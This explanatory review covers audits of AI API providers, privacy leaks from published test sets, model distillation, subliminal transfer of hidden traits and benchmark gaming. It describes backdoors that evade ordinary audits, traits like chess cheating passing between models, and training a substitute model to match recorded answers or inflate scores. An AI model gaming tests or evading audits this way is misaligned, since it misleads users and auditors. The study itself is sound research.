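*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a company preprint, tests a harder case, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model and the auditor does not know the provider's settings. These settings include temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and a penalty on words the model has already used. The provider may also add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message.

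API-TAIL also requires the weights of the claimed model. For each API answer, it calculates how surprising the text is to that model, compared with what the model would normally write:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The sums run over the answer's tokens. The surprise sₜ is larger for less likely tokens, and Hₜ and σₜ² are its expected value and variance at that point. If the model wrote the answer itself, z should be near 0.

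A different temperature would make all the answers more or less surprising, so the method first finds the temperature at which the z values in the whole batch add up to about zero. It then counts the answers with z above 3. If z followed a normal distribution, 200 honest answers would contain any of these only about a quarter of the time. Unusual but honest settings produce more, so the auditor simulates 16 to 19 such settings and sets the threshold high enough for all of them to pass. The resulting thresholds were between five and eight answers out of 200.

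The table shows the method's power when the provider sends 10% of requests to another model. Each row gives the claimed model, the maximum answer length, and the substitute model.

| Claimed model | Answer length | Substitute | 100 requests | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B (provider A) | 19% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30 tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 100% | 100% |
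| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B (provider A) | 41% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B (developer's platform) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 30 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 56% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 400 tokens | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With 200 requests, power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 combinations tested. A hundred prompts were often enough to detect a model from another family, but not the previous release of the same model. Longer answers usually made detection easier.

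The third and fourth rows involve the same substitute model served by two companies. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution in 69% of audits for one company and in none for the other. How a company serves a model can therefore affect detection as much as which model it is.

Mei and colleagues also ran their own adaptations of the two older tests on the short answers, with the same allowance for honest settings. Neither test ever detected the 10% substitution with 200 requests. This doesn't contradict the earlier papers, because Gao and colleagues tested models that had changed completely and compared them with only one or two honest versions. The MMD test had only two answers per prompt in the main comparison, but it also detected nothing in a separate check with ten.

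Their own power figures come from simulated audits, in which the honest 90% of answers came from a local copy rather than a commercial service. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Why honest providers can fail

The same weights can give different answers on different serving software, even with identical settings, as Pape and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments cited by Mei and colleagues. Computers round as they calculate, so programs that do the sums in a different order can get slightly different results. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token. If this happened to 1 token in 1,000, about a third of 400-token answers would change somewhere.

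Small differences like these matter most to an auditor who expects the new answers to match the recorded ones word for word. Statistical tests are less sensitive to them, but can still fail an honest provider because of its settings. When Mei and colleagues did not include penalties on repeated words in their simulated settings, API-TAIL flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short answers. With penalties included, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. The test still flagged another provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

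The auditor also has to decide which changes are acceptable. Gao and colleagues count quantization as a change that users should know about. Mei and colleagues include some quantized versions among the honest settings, so their test, API-TAIL, deliberately lets many of them pass. A provider that sells a model "at full precision" could therefore serve a quantized version and still pass.

Allowing for more settings reduces false alarms but makes real substitutions harder to detect. For a closed model, the provider may be the only party that knows which settings are normal. It could publish recorded answers for each serving configuration it uses and the dates when it changed configurations.

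Partial substitution weakens these tests further. If a fraction q of answers comes from another model, the MMD falls to q² times its value under complete replacement. At 10% substitution, the MMD is one hundredth as large, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the change. API-TAIL does better because it looks for individual answers that seem out of place, but at that rate a batch of 200 contains only about 20 substituted answers.

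### What a match proves

A match is evidence that the model gives similar answers to these prompts under the settings in use that day. The strength of that evidence depends on the power of the test. If a test detects a substitution only 33% of the time, a provider that makes that substitution will pass about two audits out of three.

A match on the test prompts is evidence about other prompts only to the extent that changes to a model spread widely across its answers. They often do, though in theory a model could match on every prompt in the set and differ everywhere else. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B briefly on computer code, and their test detected the difference from its continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. The add-on that Talaei and colleagues trained on a model's answers to ordinary prompts also picked up the model's hidden preference for Fanta. But a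 backdoor that does nothing until a trigger appears might leave no detectable sign in 100 ordinary answers.

A match also does not show that a model is safe. If the reference model gives a dangerous answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, a perfect copy does the same. A mismatch is equally weak evidence of harm. When Gao and colleagues compared versions of the models on coding problems, the distance between two versions' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy.

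A match is most useful when someone has already tested the reference model thoroughly. The auditor then has some reason to apply those results to the model now running, at least for behaviour that is common in ordinary use.

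## What does a published test set reveal about the model and its training data?

The answers in a published test set carry information about the model, which is why an auditor can recognise the model from them. Anyone else who downloads the test set gets that information too, and some of it may concern things the provider wants to keep private, such as the model's design or the records in its training data.

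The two main kinds of attack on training data are membership inference and reconstruction. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the data. This alone can do harm. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on notes about HIV patients, anyone who learns that a man's notes were in the training data also learns his diagnosis. Reconstruction means recovering what the records contain.

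### How much can the file hold?

Information theory limits how much any file can reveal. A file that could have turned out in N different ways carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the provider's 100 prompts are questions with four options, each recorded answer carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and all 100 carry at most 200 bits. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the answers could reveal at most six phone numbers.

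Longer answers raise the limit on how much a test set can reveal. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each word of an answer carries up to 15.6 bits, so 100 answers of 200 words carry up to about 310,000 bits. If the provider publishes the model's probability for every word in the vocabulary at one point in each answer, the file contains 100 × 50,000 = 5 million numbers. The table lists the formats from least to most revealing.

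| What the provider publishes | Most it can carry about the model and private data |
|---|---|
| Prompts only, written without using either | nothing |
| One overall score | under 7 bits |
| Right or wrong for each item | 100 bits |
| Chosen answers, four options each | 200 bits |
| Full text answers, 200 words each | about 310,000 bits |
| Full probabilities for one word per answer | 5 million numbers |
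| Synthetic prompts optimised against private data (50 words, each stored as 3,000 numbers) | 15 million numbers |

Real leakage is usually far below these limits, because any competent model would produce much of the same text. But a file with a low limit can still be unsafe. Whether one person was in the training data is a single bit, so 100 right-or-wrong marks could in theory settle the question for 100 people. The file's contents also matter more than its size. One text answer that repeats a patient's notes does more damage than millions of probabilities for ordinary words. If the provider copied the prompts from users' private conversations, the prompts expose those conversations even without the answers.

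Experimental evidence supports the view that a model's probabilities reveal more than its chosen answers. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher network on random data, which it could only memorise because there was no rule to learn. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for some of the examples. The student could label other memorised examples that were not in its own training data, in some cases perfectly. The labels alone could not have taught it this, because random labels carry no information about one another. The effect depended strongly on how much the researchers smoothed the probabilities.

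### An attack on distilled images

Optimised synthetic inputs rank last because they contain the most numbers and because distillation fits those numbers to the private data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, tried to work backwards from distilled images to the model and data behind them. They call their method the Information Revelation Attack. The attacker has the published images, a collection of similar public images, and a list of the networks and distillation methods that the publisher might have used. The attack has three stages:

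1. **Architecture.** The attacker makes new distilled sets with every combination of method and network on the list, trains models on them, and records how the loss falls during training. A classifier learns to recognise each combination from its loss curve. The attacker then trains a model on the published set and gives its curve to the classifier.
2. **Membership.** The attacker trains a local copy on the published set. Because the copy runs on the attacker's own computer, the attacker can read the outputs of every layer. A second classifier uses them to judge whether a given picture was in the private data.
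3. **Reconstruction.** The attacker trains an image generator on the public pictures. The local copy steers it towards pictures that the copy assigns to a chosen class and that fit the course of the copy's own training.

The distilled sets held between 1,000 and 10,000 images. In most tests, the first stage identified the correct combination of method and network more than 75% of the time. With 20 possible combinations (five methods and four networks), guessing would succeed 5% of the time. The table gives the results of the other two stages as ranges across methods, networks and set sizes.

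| Private dataset | Classes | Membership accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false alarms | Reconstructions counted as successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70–94% | 3–78% | 77–95% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 59–83% | 0.3–30% | 52–63% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 61–79% | 0.7–20% | 32–37% |

Guessing gives a membership accuracy of 50%. The next column gives a stricter measure, the share of members that the attack finds when it wrongly flags only 1 non-member in 1,000 as a member. Guessing would find 0.1% of members at that rate. An attacker who wants to expose particular people needs few false alarms.

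Sets that trained better copies tended to leak more. With one method and network on CIFAR-10, increasing the set from 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic images raised the copy's accuracy from 57% to 66% and the share of members found from 11% to 54%. Chen and colleagues suggest that modern distillation methods store the path that the original network's weights took during training. A copy that follows the same path ends up with similar weights, so it also inherits whatever the original memorised.

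### What those success rates measure

The reconstruction figures are weaker evidence of recovered private data than they seem. Chen and colleagues count a generated picture as a recovered member of the private data if the victim's model assigns it to the target class. If the target class is "frog", any picture the model classifies as a frog therefore counts as recovered, even if it resembles none of the frogs in the private data.

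When both of the signals that steer the generator were switched off in the paper's control experiment, the generator learned only from public pictures, and 47% of its output still counted as successful. With both signals on, the figure was 94%. The steering also roughly halved the distance between the generated pictures and the nearest real ones, measured on the features that a network extracts from them. The attack therefore seems to learn what the private classes look like, but there is no evidence that it can recover a particular person's photograph.

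The membership results have a more basic problem. According to the paper, the researchers distilled 80% of the training pictures and used the other 20%, which did not go into the distilled set, as the "member" samples. If that description is correct, the attack cannot have been detecting which pictures the publisher distilled. It may have learned to tell CIFAR-10 pictures from those in CINIC-10, the similar public collection. If the description is a mistake, the results may be sound, but other researchers will need the code to check.

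The architecture stage can identify only designs on the attacker's list, so a classifier that chooses from 20 combinations cannot identify a provider's unpublished design. The later stages may not need the correct architecture, though. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues trained every local copy as a ResNet18, whichever network had produced the distilled set.

The membership classifier worked much better when it could inspect a copy of the model. In one CIFAR-10 test, it was right 88% of the time using the outputs of the copy's inner layers and 67% using only the final output. At the strict false-alarm rate, it found 53% of members with the inner layers and 3% without them. For a language model, this attack would therefore require a copy that reproduced the original's inner workings as well as its answers, and 100 prompts with text answers may not be enough to train one.

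### Starting from private data

Dong and colleagues argued in 2022 that dataset distillation could protect privacy "for free", but Carlini and colleagues disputed this the same year. *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) used membership inference attacks to show that privacy risks remained. The attacks' success depended on how far distillation compressed the data, how many classes there were, and how the synthetic images were initialised.

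Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, ran a stricter test. They gave 500 CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels. A model can't infer the label "truck" from a picture of a cat, so it has to memorise the picture. This makes wrongly labelled pictures a good stand-in for the most exposed records. For each method, the researchers trained 32 models, with each test picture in the private data for 16 of them and absent for the other 16. The attack used only the final models, which had been trained on synthetic data.

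Distillation often begins with real private pictures and gradually alters them. In a method called distribution matching, this starting point accounted for almost all of the leakage. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack found 18% of members when the synthetic images started as private pictures and 0.24% when they started as random noise. Among sets that started from private pictures, the attack found 89% of the planted pictures used as starting points but only 0.16% of the others. However, starting from noise reduced the accuracy of models trained on the set from 84% to 73%.

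A similar risk could arise with prompts. Suppose the provider starts with 100 real conversations and uses an optimiser to change a few words until the set predicts benchmark scores well. The people whose conversations were used could then be much more exposed than everyone else in the training data.

Membership tests can also miss leaks that anyone could see. When Zhao and Zhang looked at synthetic images that trajectory matching had made from private pictures, many were obvious near-copies of the originals, yet the membership attack had found only 1.5% of members. They think the attack failed because the models had memorised the altered versions and responded to the originals much as they would to any other picture. Starting from similar public pictures avoided both problems and lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.8% to 80.4%.

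Conversely, a set of prompts could look harmless to a reader while the probabilities published with it reveal what the model has memorised. In data-free knowledge distillation, a generator makes synthetic pictures, a teacher model gives its probabilities for them, and a student trains on the results. The student never sees a private picture, yet the attack found 43% of members. The teacher's outputs for one synthetic picture and one private picture had a correlation of almost 0.999, although the pictures looked nothing alike.

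Selecting real records instead of making synthetic ones has its own privacy risk. Zhao and Zhang tested a method that keeps the pictures a model most often forgets during training, since these tend to be informative. It kept 74% of the wrongly labelled pictures, compared with about 40% for random selection. Some ordinary pictures that were safe in the full dataset also became much easier to identify in the smaller one. A provider that picks the most informative prompts from private conversations may likewise select the most unusual ones, whose authors are the easiest to recognise.

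### Checking released text for leaks

The closest evidence to the running example comes from synthetic text. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, describe an audit that uses only data and never queries the model. It works like this:

1. Split the private records at random into two halves. Generate the synthetic text from one half and hold back the other.
2. List details that occur in only one person's records, such as a phone number or an unusual run of words.
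3. Count how many of these details appear in the synthetic text, separately for each half.
4. Compare the two counts.

The generator was not given the held-back half, so matches with that half cannot be leaks from the records it was given. Amin and colleagues call these matches phantom disclosures. They can arise by chance, because the generator has learned what phone numbers usually look like, or because an underlying language model saw the same records on the web. A language model fine-tuned on fictitious financial documents reproduced 763 personal details that were each unique to one record, and 271 of them matched the held-back half. Counting all 763 as leaks would have greatly overstated the problem.

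In another test, the researchers asked a Gemini model to rewrite records without including personal information or copying exact sentences. Its rewritten job advertisements still contained 121 unique personal details, 116 from the half it had rewritten and 5 from the other half. If the rewriting had leaked nothing, the two counts should have been about equal.

The audit can also compare meanings instead of exact words. In a test on unusual reader comments from the *New York Times*, a comment that the model had rewritten was closer in meaning to the synthetic text than a held-back comment in 93% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, and an older test based on planted records reached only 51%. A paraphrase can reveal a private record even when a search for matching phrases finds nothing, just as the image experiments produced near-copies that membership tests missed.

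Rewriting makes the attacker's task easy because every private record has its own synthetic version. The model fine-tuned on financial documents generated new documents rather than rewriting existing ones, and the best membership score for it was 63%. A provider that paraphrases 100 conversations to make 100 prompts is closer to rewriting.

Amin and colleagues argue that their audit, which examines only the data, takes less computation than tests that query the model. They also argue that it shows which details leaked, while model-based tests give each record a single score without an explanation. But their experiments compare it only with another data-only method, so they don't show which kind of audit finds more leakage.

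That other method comes from *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025), which does explain how the two kinds of test can disagree. The researchers planted artificial records in the training data and looked for traces of them. Records with very odd wording were easier to detect with access to the model, but harder to detect in the synthetic text because they influenced it less. A file can therefore pass an audit of its text even though the model that generated it has memorised an odd record. In the running example, an attacker can read the published file and query the model through its API, so the provider would need both kinds of test.

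A set of 100 prompts is also very small for this audit. With an even split, five matches from five different records would all fall in the training half by luck about 3% of the time, so the provider would need at least five such matches for reasonable evidence of a leak. Finding no matches would be only weak evidence against rare leaks. Outsiders can't run the test because it requires the private records, including a half that was not used to train the generator.

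None of these experiments used a small set of optimised prompts with recorded text answers. Starting from private records is probably dangerous for such a set as well, since the rewriting experiments show a similar effect in text. Leakage through published probabilities is plausible for language models, though the evidence above comes from other kinds of network. The results of the Information Revelation Attack are much less certain to apply. The attack needs a good copy of the model, and turning optimised prompts into ordinary words would reduce their capacity from 15 million numbers to about 78,000 bits, which might remove much of the information the attack depends on.

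### Differential privacy

Tests can only look for leaks that somebody has thought of. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, explain the idea simply: a release should come out roughly the same whether or not it uses any one person's data. Let M be the randomised procedure that makes the published set, D the private data, and D′ the same data without one person. The procedure satisfies the guarantee if, for every group Y of possible outputs,

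P(M(D) ∈ Y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ Y)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ann's conversations were in the data. With ε = 1, her data can make any published set at most 2.7 times as likely, so seeing the set can raise the attacker's estimate to 2.7/3.7, or 73%, at most. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5%, and with ε = 10 it is 99.995%, which is hardly a limit at all. The usual way to get the guarantee is to train with DP-SGD, which caps the influence of each record on each training step and adds random noise. This costs accuracy. In Zhao and Zhang's tests, an unprotected image classifier was 94.8% accurate and the attack found every planted member. One version trained with DP-SGD was 90.4% accurate and the attack found 9% of members, while a more heavily protected version was 83.3% accurate and the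 attack found 0.4%.

Those accuracy figures are for trained classifiers, so they don't show how many points of mean absolute error a private set of prompts would add when predicting a benchmark score. They do allow a comparison with distillation and the other synthetic-data methods. Zhao and Zhang found that none of those methods offered a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD.

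In practice, a weak privacy guarantee can protect data better than its formula suggests. Amin and colleagues generated text with ε = 10, and their own tests found no significant leakage, although the planted-record test found a faint signal in one of the three datasets, with a membership score of 56%.

The provider also has to check what the guarantee covers. If it applies to each conversation separately and Ann contributed ten, the ε that protects her is ten times larger. If the language model that generated the prompts was previously trained on the private conversations, adding noise later does not undo that exposure. The guarantee also does not protect the provider's own secrets, such as a confidential instruction that appears in thousands of conversations, because removing one person's data would leave the instruction in everyone else's.

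The recorded answers need separate protection. A provider could make its 100 prompts with a very small ε and then publish answers from a model it trained without any privacy protection. The guarantee would cover only the prompts, so an answer could still repeat a sentence from somebody's medical notes.

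## Can someone copy the model, or its habits, from the test set?

Anyone who downloads the provider's 100 prompts and recorded answers can train another model on them. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called knowledge distillation. AI companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), but a competitor can also do it without permission.

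The simplest version uses only the teacher's text. For prompts x and teacher's answers z, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

L(θ) = −E[ log P_student(z|x) ]

The loss falls as the student assigns higher probabilities to the teacher's answers. An answer the student gives a 1% probability adds 4.6 to the loss, while one at 50% adds 0.7. If the provider also publishes the teacher's probabilities for each answer, the student can learn to match those instead, much as image networks learn from soft labels.

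### How much data does copying take?

A lookup table is enough to copy the 100 answers. A student model can also memorise answers without learning much else. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), students trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 number sequences could soon reproduce them, but stopped getting better at predicting new ones.

To copy a narrow skill, the student also has to answer new items of the same kind correctly. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) taught two such skills to an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Training on 39,600 examples raised its accuracy at counting letters in a list of words from 27% to between 95% and 98%. Learning to predict the outputs of a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others took 25,000 or 50,000 examples, depending on which parts of the model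 they trained. The examples had correct answers, so they were as good as examples from a perfect teacher.

The figures for copying general ability come from Anthropic, which has accused several Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) gives the figures for three of them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports a larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

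| What the student should learn | Examples or exchanges | Compared with 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a small random network | 25,000–50,000 | 25–50 times |
| Counting letters | 39,600 | 40 times |
| Claude's reasoning and grading (DeepSeek) | over 150,000 | 150 times |
| Claude's coding, tool use and vision (Moonshot AI) | over 3.4 million | 3,400 times |
| Claude's coding and tool use (MiniMax) | over 13 million | 13,000 times |
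| Claude's capabilities more broadly (Alibaba) | over 151 million | 151,000 times |

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks*. The companies may also have needed much less than they allegedly collected. Still, the gap between those amounts and a test set is so large that 100 or even 1,000 published answers are very unlikely to let anyone copy a language model's general ability.

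A published set also adds little to what an attacker can get by querying the model. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, enough to collect 100 answers in about three seconds. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Even a 99% cut to 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million.

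A small test set can reveal much more about a model if the model is simple. Suppose a bank's credit score is a weighted sum of 20 facts about the applicant, plus a constant. That makes 21 unknown numbers, so 21 well-chosen applicants with their recorded scores are enough to work out the whole formula. Very little data can also be enough to train a simple control policy, as with the four-example sets for robot tasks, though researchers had optimised those examples for that purpose.

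Small sets might also help a student that already has most of an ability. The letter-counting and random-network figures are for skills the student lacked or had only weakly. A hundred answers that refuse requests in the same distinctive way could probably teach a capable student to refuse in that style, and 1,000 long worked solutions might improve how it sets out its reasoning. A provider that values such things should look at the content of its recorded answers as well as their number.

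### Habits hidden in unrelated data

A student may also pick up habits that a reader can't see in the teacher's answers. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

1. Give the teacher a system prompt that tells it to love cats.
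2. Ask it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Train a student on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Each dataset had 10,000 examples. Before training on the numbers, the student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mentioned cats in 9.5% of its answers about favourite animals. Afterwards, it did so in up to 39%. The effect varied a lot between animals, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer.

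Cloud and colleagues found the effect with both prompted and fine-tuned teacher models, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026).

Dubiński and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, have since shown that the effect extends beyond simple preferences. They collected answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions from a teacher model that was good at counting letters, after removing anything related to letters or spelling. A student trained on the text of these answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a version of the experiment with somewhat weaker transfer, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve.

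Other traits transferred when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. One teacher answered in French whenever a question contained a female name. Its student, trained on about 90,000 number sequences, did this for 23.5% of such questions and never for questions with male names. Another teacher cheated at chess. Its student tried to cheat in 10.9% of games before training on the teacher's number sequences and in 58.3% afterwards.

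Whether a trait transfers can depend on the format of the answers. When a student was trained on the random-network teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, its answers accounted for 38% of the variation in that network's outputs. A student trained only on the text learned to answer with four numbers, but its answers accounted for none of the variation. A provider can therefore reduce the risk by publishing text without probabilities, but the letter-counting result shows that some risk remains.

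### Why shared starting weights matter

Subliminal learning works best when the student and teacher start from the same weights. Dubiński and colleagues note that Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

A toy example shows why. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. Its answer about animals depends on a, and its number sequences depend on a + b. The teacher that favours owls is a copy of this model with a raised by 1, so its number output is also 1 higher. The student starts from the original weights and trains only on the numbers. Training raises a and b equally, because they affect the numbers equally, and stops when each has risen by 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's numbers, but its answer about animals has also moved halfway to the teacher's.

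Something similar holds for one small training step in a real network. Let Δ be a small difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let J(x) describe how the outputs for input x respond to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its step is ηJ(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and Δ is

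η‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student started from different weights, its J(x) would also be different and this guarantee would disappear.

The calculation doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of steps. It also assumes that the trait comes from a change in the weights, but the cat-loving teacher differs only in its system prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a way to connect the two cases. They argue that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activations, and they found that training on the teacher's numbers pushes the student weakly in the same direction.

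Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no purpose. They trained a teacher on labelled digits, then took a student that had the same starting weights as the teacher and trained it to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to recognise digits even though its training included no images of digits.

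A habit can sometimes pass between models that don't share weights, though. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The Llama model never named cats as its favourite before training, but did so in a few percent of its answers afterwards. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

### Is it an artefact of the training method?

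The main dispute is about low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small add-on:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r is their width, and α scales the change. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

Nief and colleagues found that the preference for cats transferred most strongly at LoRA rank 8, much less at rank 2, and not at all at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three models.

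Two replies challenge this conclusion. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its bias by adding a vector to its activations instead of using a prompt. With 10,000 examples from this teacher, the bias transferred even under full fine-tuning. Prompted teachers did worse in their tests, with meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

Feng and colleagues kept the original prompted teacher but changed the training. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait best. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference for cats with 500,000 examples, while a preference for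 dogs took a million.

They suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset one example at a time, while a more restricted student has to find a simple change that explains all the examples, such as the teacher's bias. This fits the experiment by Talaei and colleagues in which small add-ons showed a hidden preference for Fanta more clearly than full copies did.

The replies show that the effect doesn't require LoRA, but it still depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues report each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer. When they chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number sequences, as an ordinary developer might, preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

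Their reply also doesn't address Nief and colleagues' finding that the students mentioned cats far less often when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. The students mentioned cats in 39% of answers with the same system prompt, 2.6% with no system prompt, and 1% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues tested their students under the same default system prompt as in training, so they could not have seen this drop.

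The student doesn't always pick up exactly the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher with a preference for emerald can raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than "emerald". They compared 30 possible answers in each of 900 cases, and in 75.3% of the cases some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait. If the teacher's trait had no special advantage, this would happen about 97% of the time, so training does favour that trait, but often raises another answer more. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss a related one.

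### Training on a published audit set

A hundred recorded answers are unlikely to pass on a hidden trait by themselves. Zhao and Zhong's smallest training sets had 5,000 examples, and most of the other experiments used at least 10,000. Repeating a small set is a poor substitute for more data. After 40 passes over the same 10,000 examples, Feng and colleagues' higher-rank students showed less of the trait than students trained twice on 25,800 different examples. But a developer could reach 10,000 examples by combining 100 published sets of 100 items, if all the answers came from the same model.

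The provider itself is most exposed to this risk if it trains its next model from the same starting weights. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model on answers from another version of that model is similarly exposed. A competitor with its own base model is less exposed to hidden signals, but ordinary text can also carry traits between model families. Draganov and colleagues showed this in 2026 using a teacher model's answers to everyday instructions. The teacher had a hidden preference, such as for Catholicism, which transferred even though they had filtered out answers that referred to it. Feng and colleagues found that about 1 in 200 of the remaining answers still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". When they made a new dataset with a different filter, the trait transferred about half as often in one test, so some of the signal was in words that a careful reader could have noticed.

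The content of the test items may also affect how easily a model's habits can be copied. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish transferred a bias better than medical text did, so 100 medical questions may transfer less bias than 100 random strings.

Optimised or carefully selected items could each transmit much more of a model's habits than ordinary ones. In logit-linear selection, the attacker filters existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers without generating new ones, keeping the pairs where a prompt such as "You really love owls" most increases the teacher model's preference for the preferred answer. Feng and colleagues found that student models trained on such pairs can acquire the love of owls, in one case from 15,000 pairs. No published study appears to have tested whether an optimised set of 100 prompts could do the same.

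Rewriting the answers may help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. But an auditor could not use the rewritten answers for replay.

A developer who wants to train on the set can also check it for a hidden trait first. Morgulis and Hewitt froze the student model and trained a single vector on the teacher's number sequences. The result closely resembled the vector that had biased the teacher, and when they added it to the model's activations, the bias appeared in the model's answers to neutral prompts. But they had 10,000 examples and an unusually strong signal, so the method might find nothing in 100 ordinary answers. Leaving the audit set out of the training data is easier.

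## Can a model learn to pass a published set without the ability it tests?

A model trained on a published audit set may pick up the habits of the model that answered it, or it may just learn the answers. Suppose a model scores 60% on the 10,000-item benchmark, and the provider's 100 prompts are typical items from it, so the model gets 60 of them right. If it then memorises all 100 answers and learns nothing else, its score on the compact test set rises to 100%. Its score on the full benchmark rises to only 60.4%, because it gets just 40 more items right.

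### Why a small set is cheap to game

Gaming a test means raising the score without gaining the ability it tests. To raise a model's score from 60% to 80%, a provider needs the model to memorise 20 more right answers on a compact set of 100 items, compared with 2,000 on a full benchmark of 10,000. If prompts are 50 words long and answers are 200, the published compact set is about 25,000 words long, so training on it costs very little. The provider can also stop at 80%, which looks less suspicious than a perfect score.

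Replay is just as easy to game. A provider that secretly serves a cheaper model could train it to give the recorded answers to the 100 prompts without making its other answers any closer to those of the model it replaced.

In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied gaming on two larger benchmarks. MMLU has 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems, has 24 tasks. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of subjects or tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place. They did not train any models, but assumed that training on a task gives a perfect score on that task and changes nothing else.

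If the leaderboard ranks models by their average score, the calculation is simple. Let m be the number of tasks and Δ the gap between the model's average and the leader's. List the points the model could gain on each task, largest first, as G₁, G₂ and so on. The developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ mΔ

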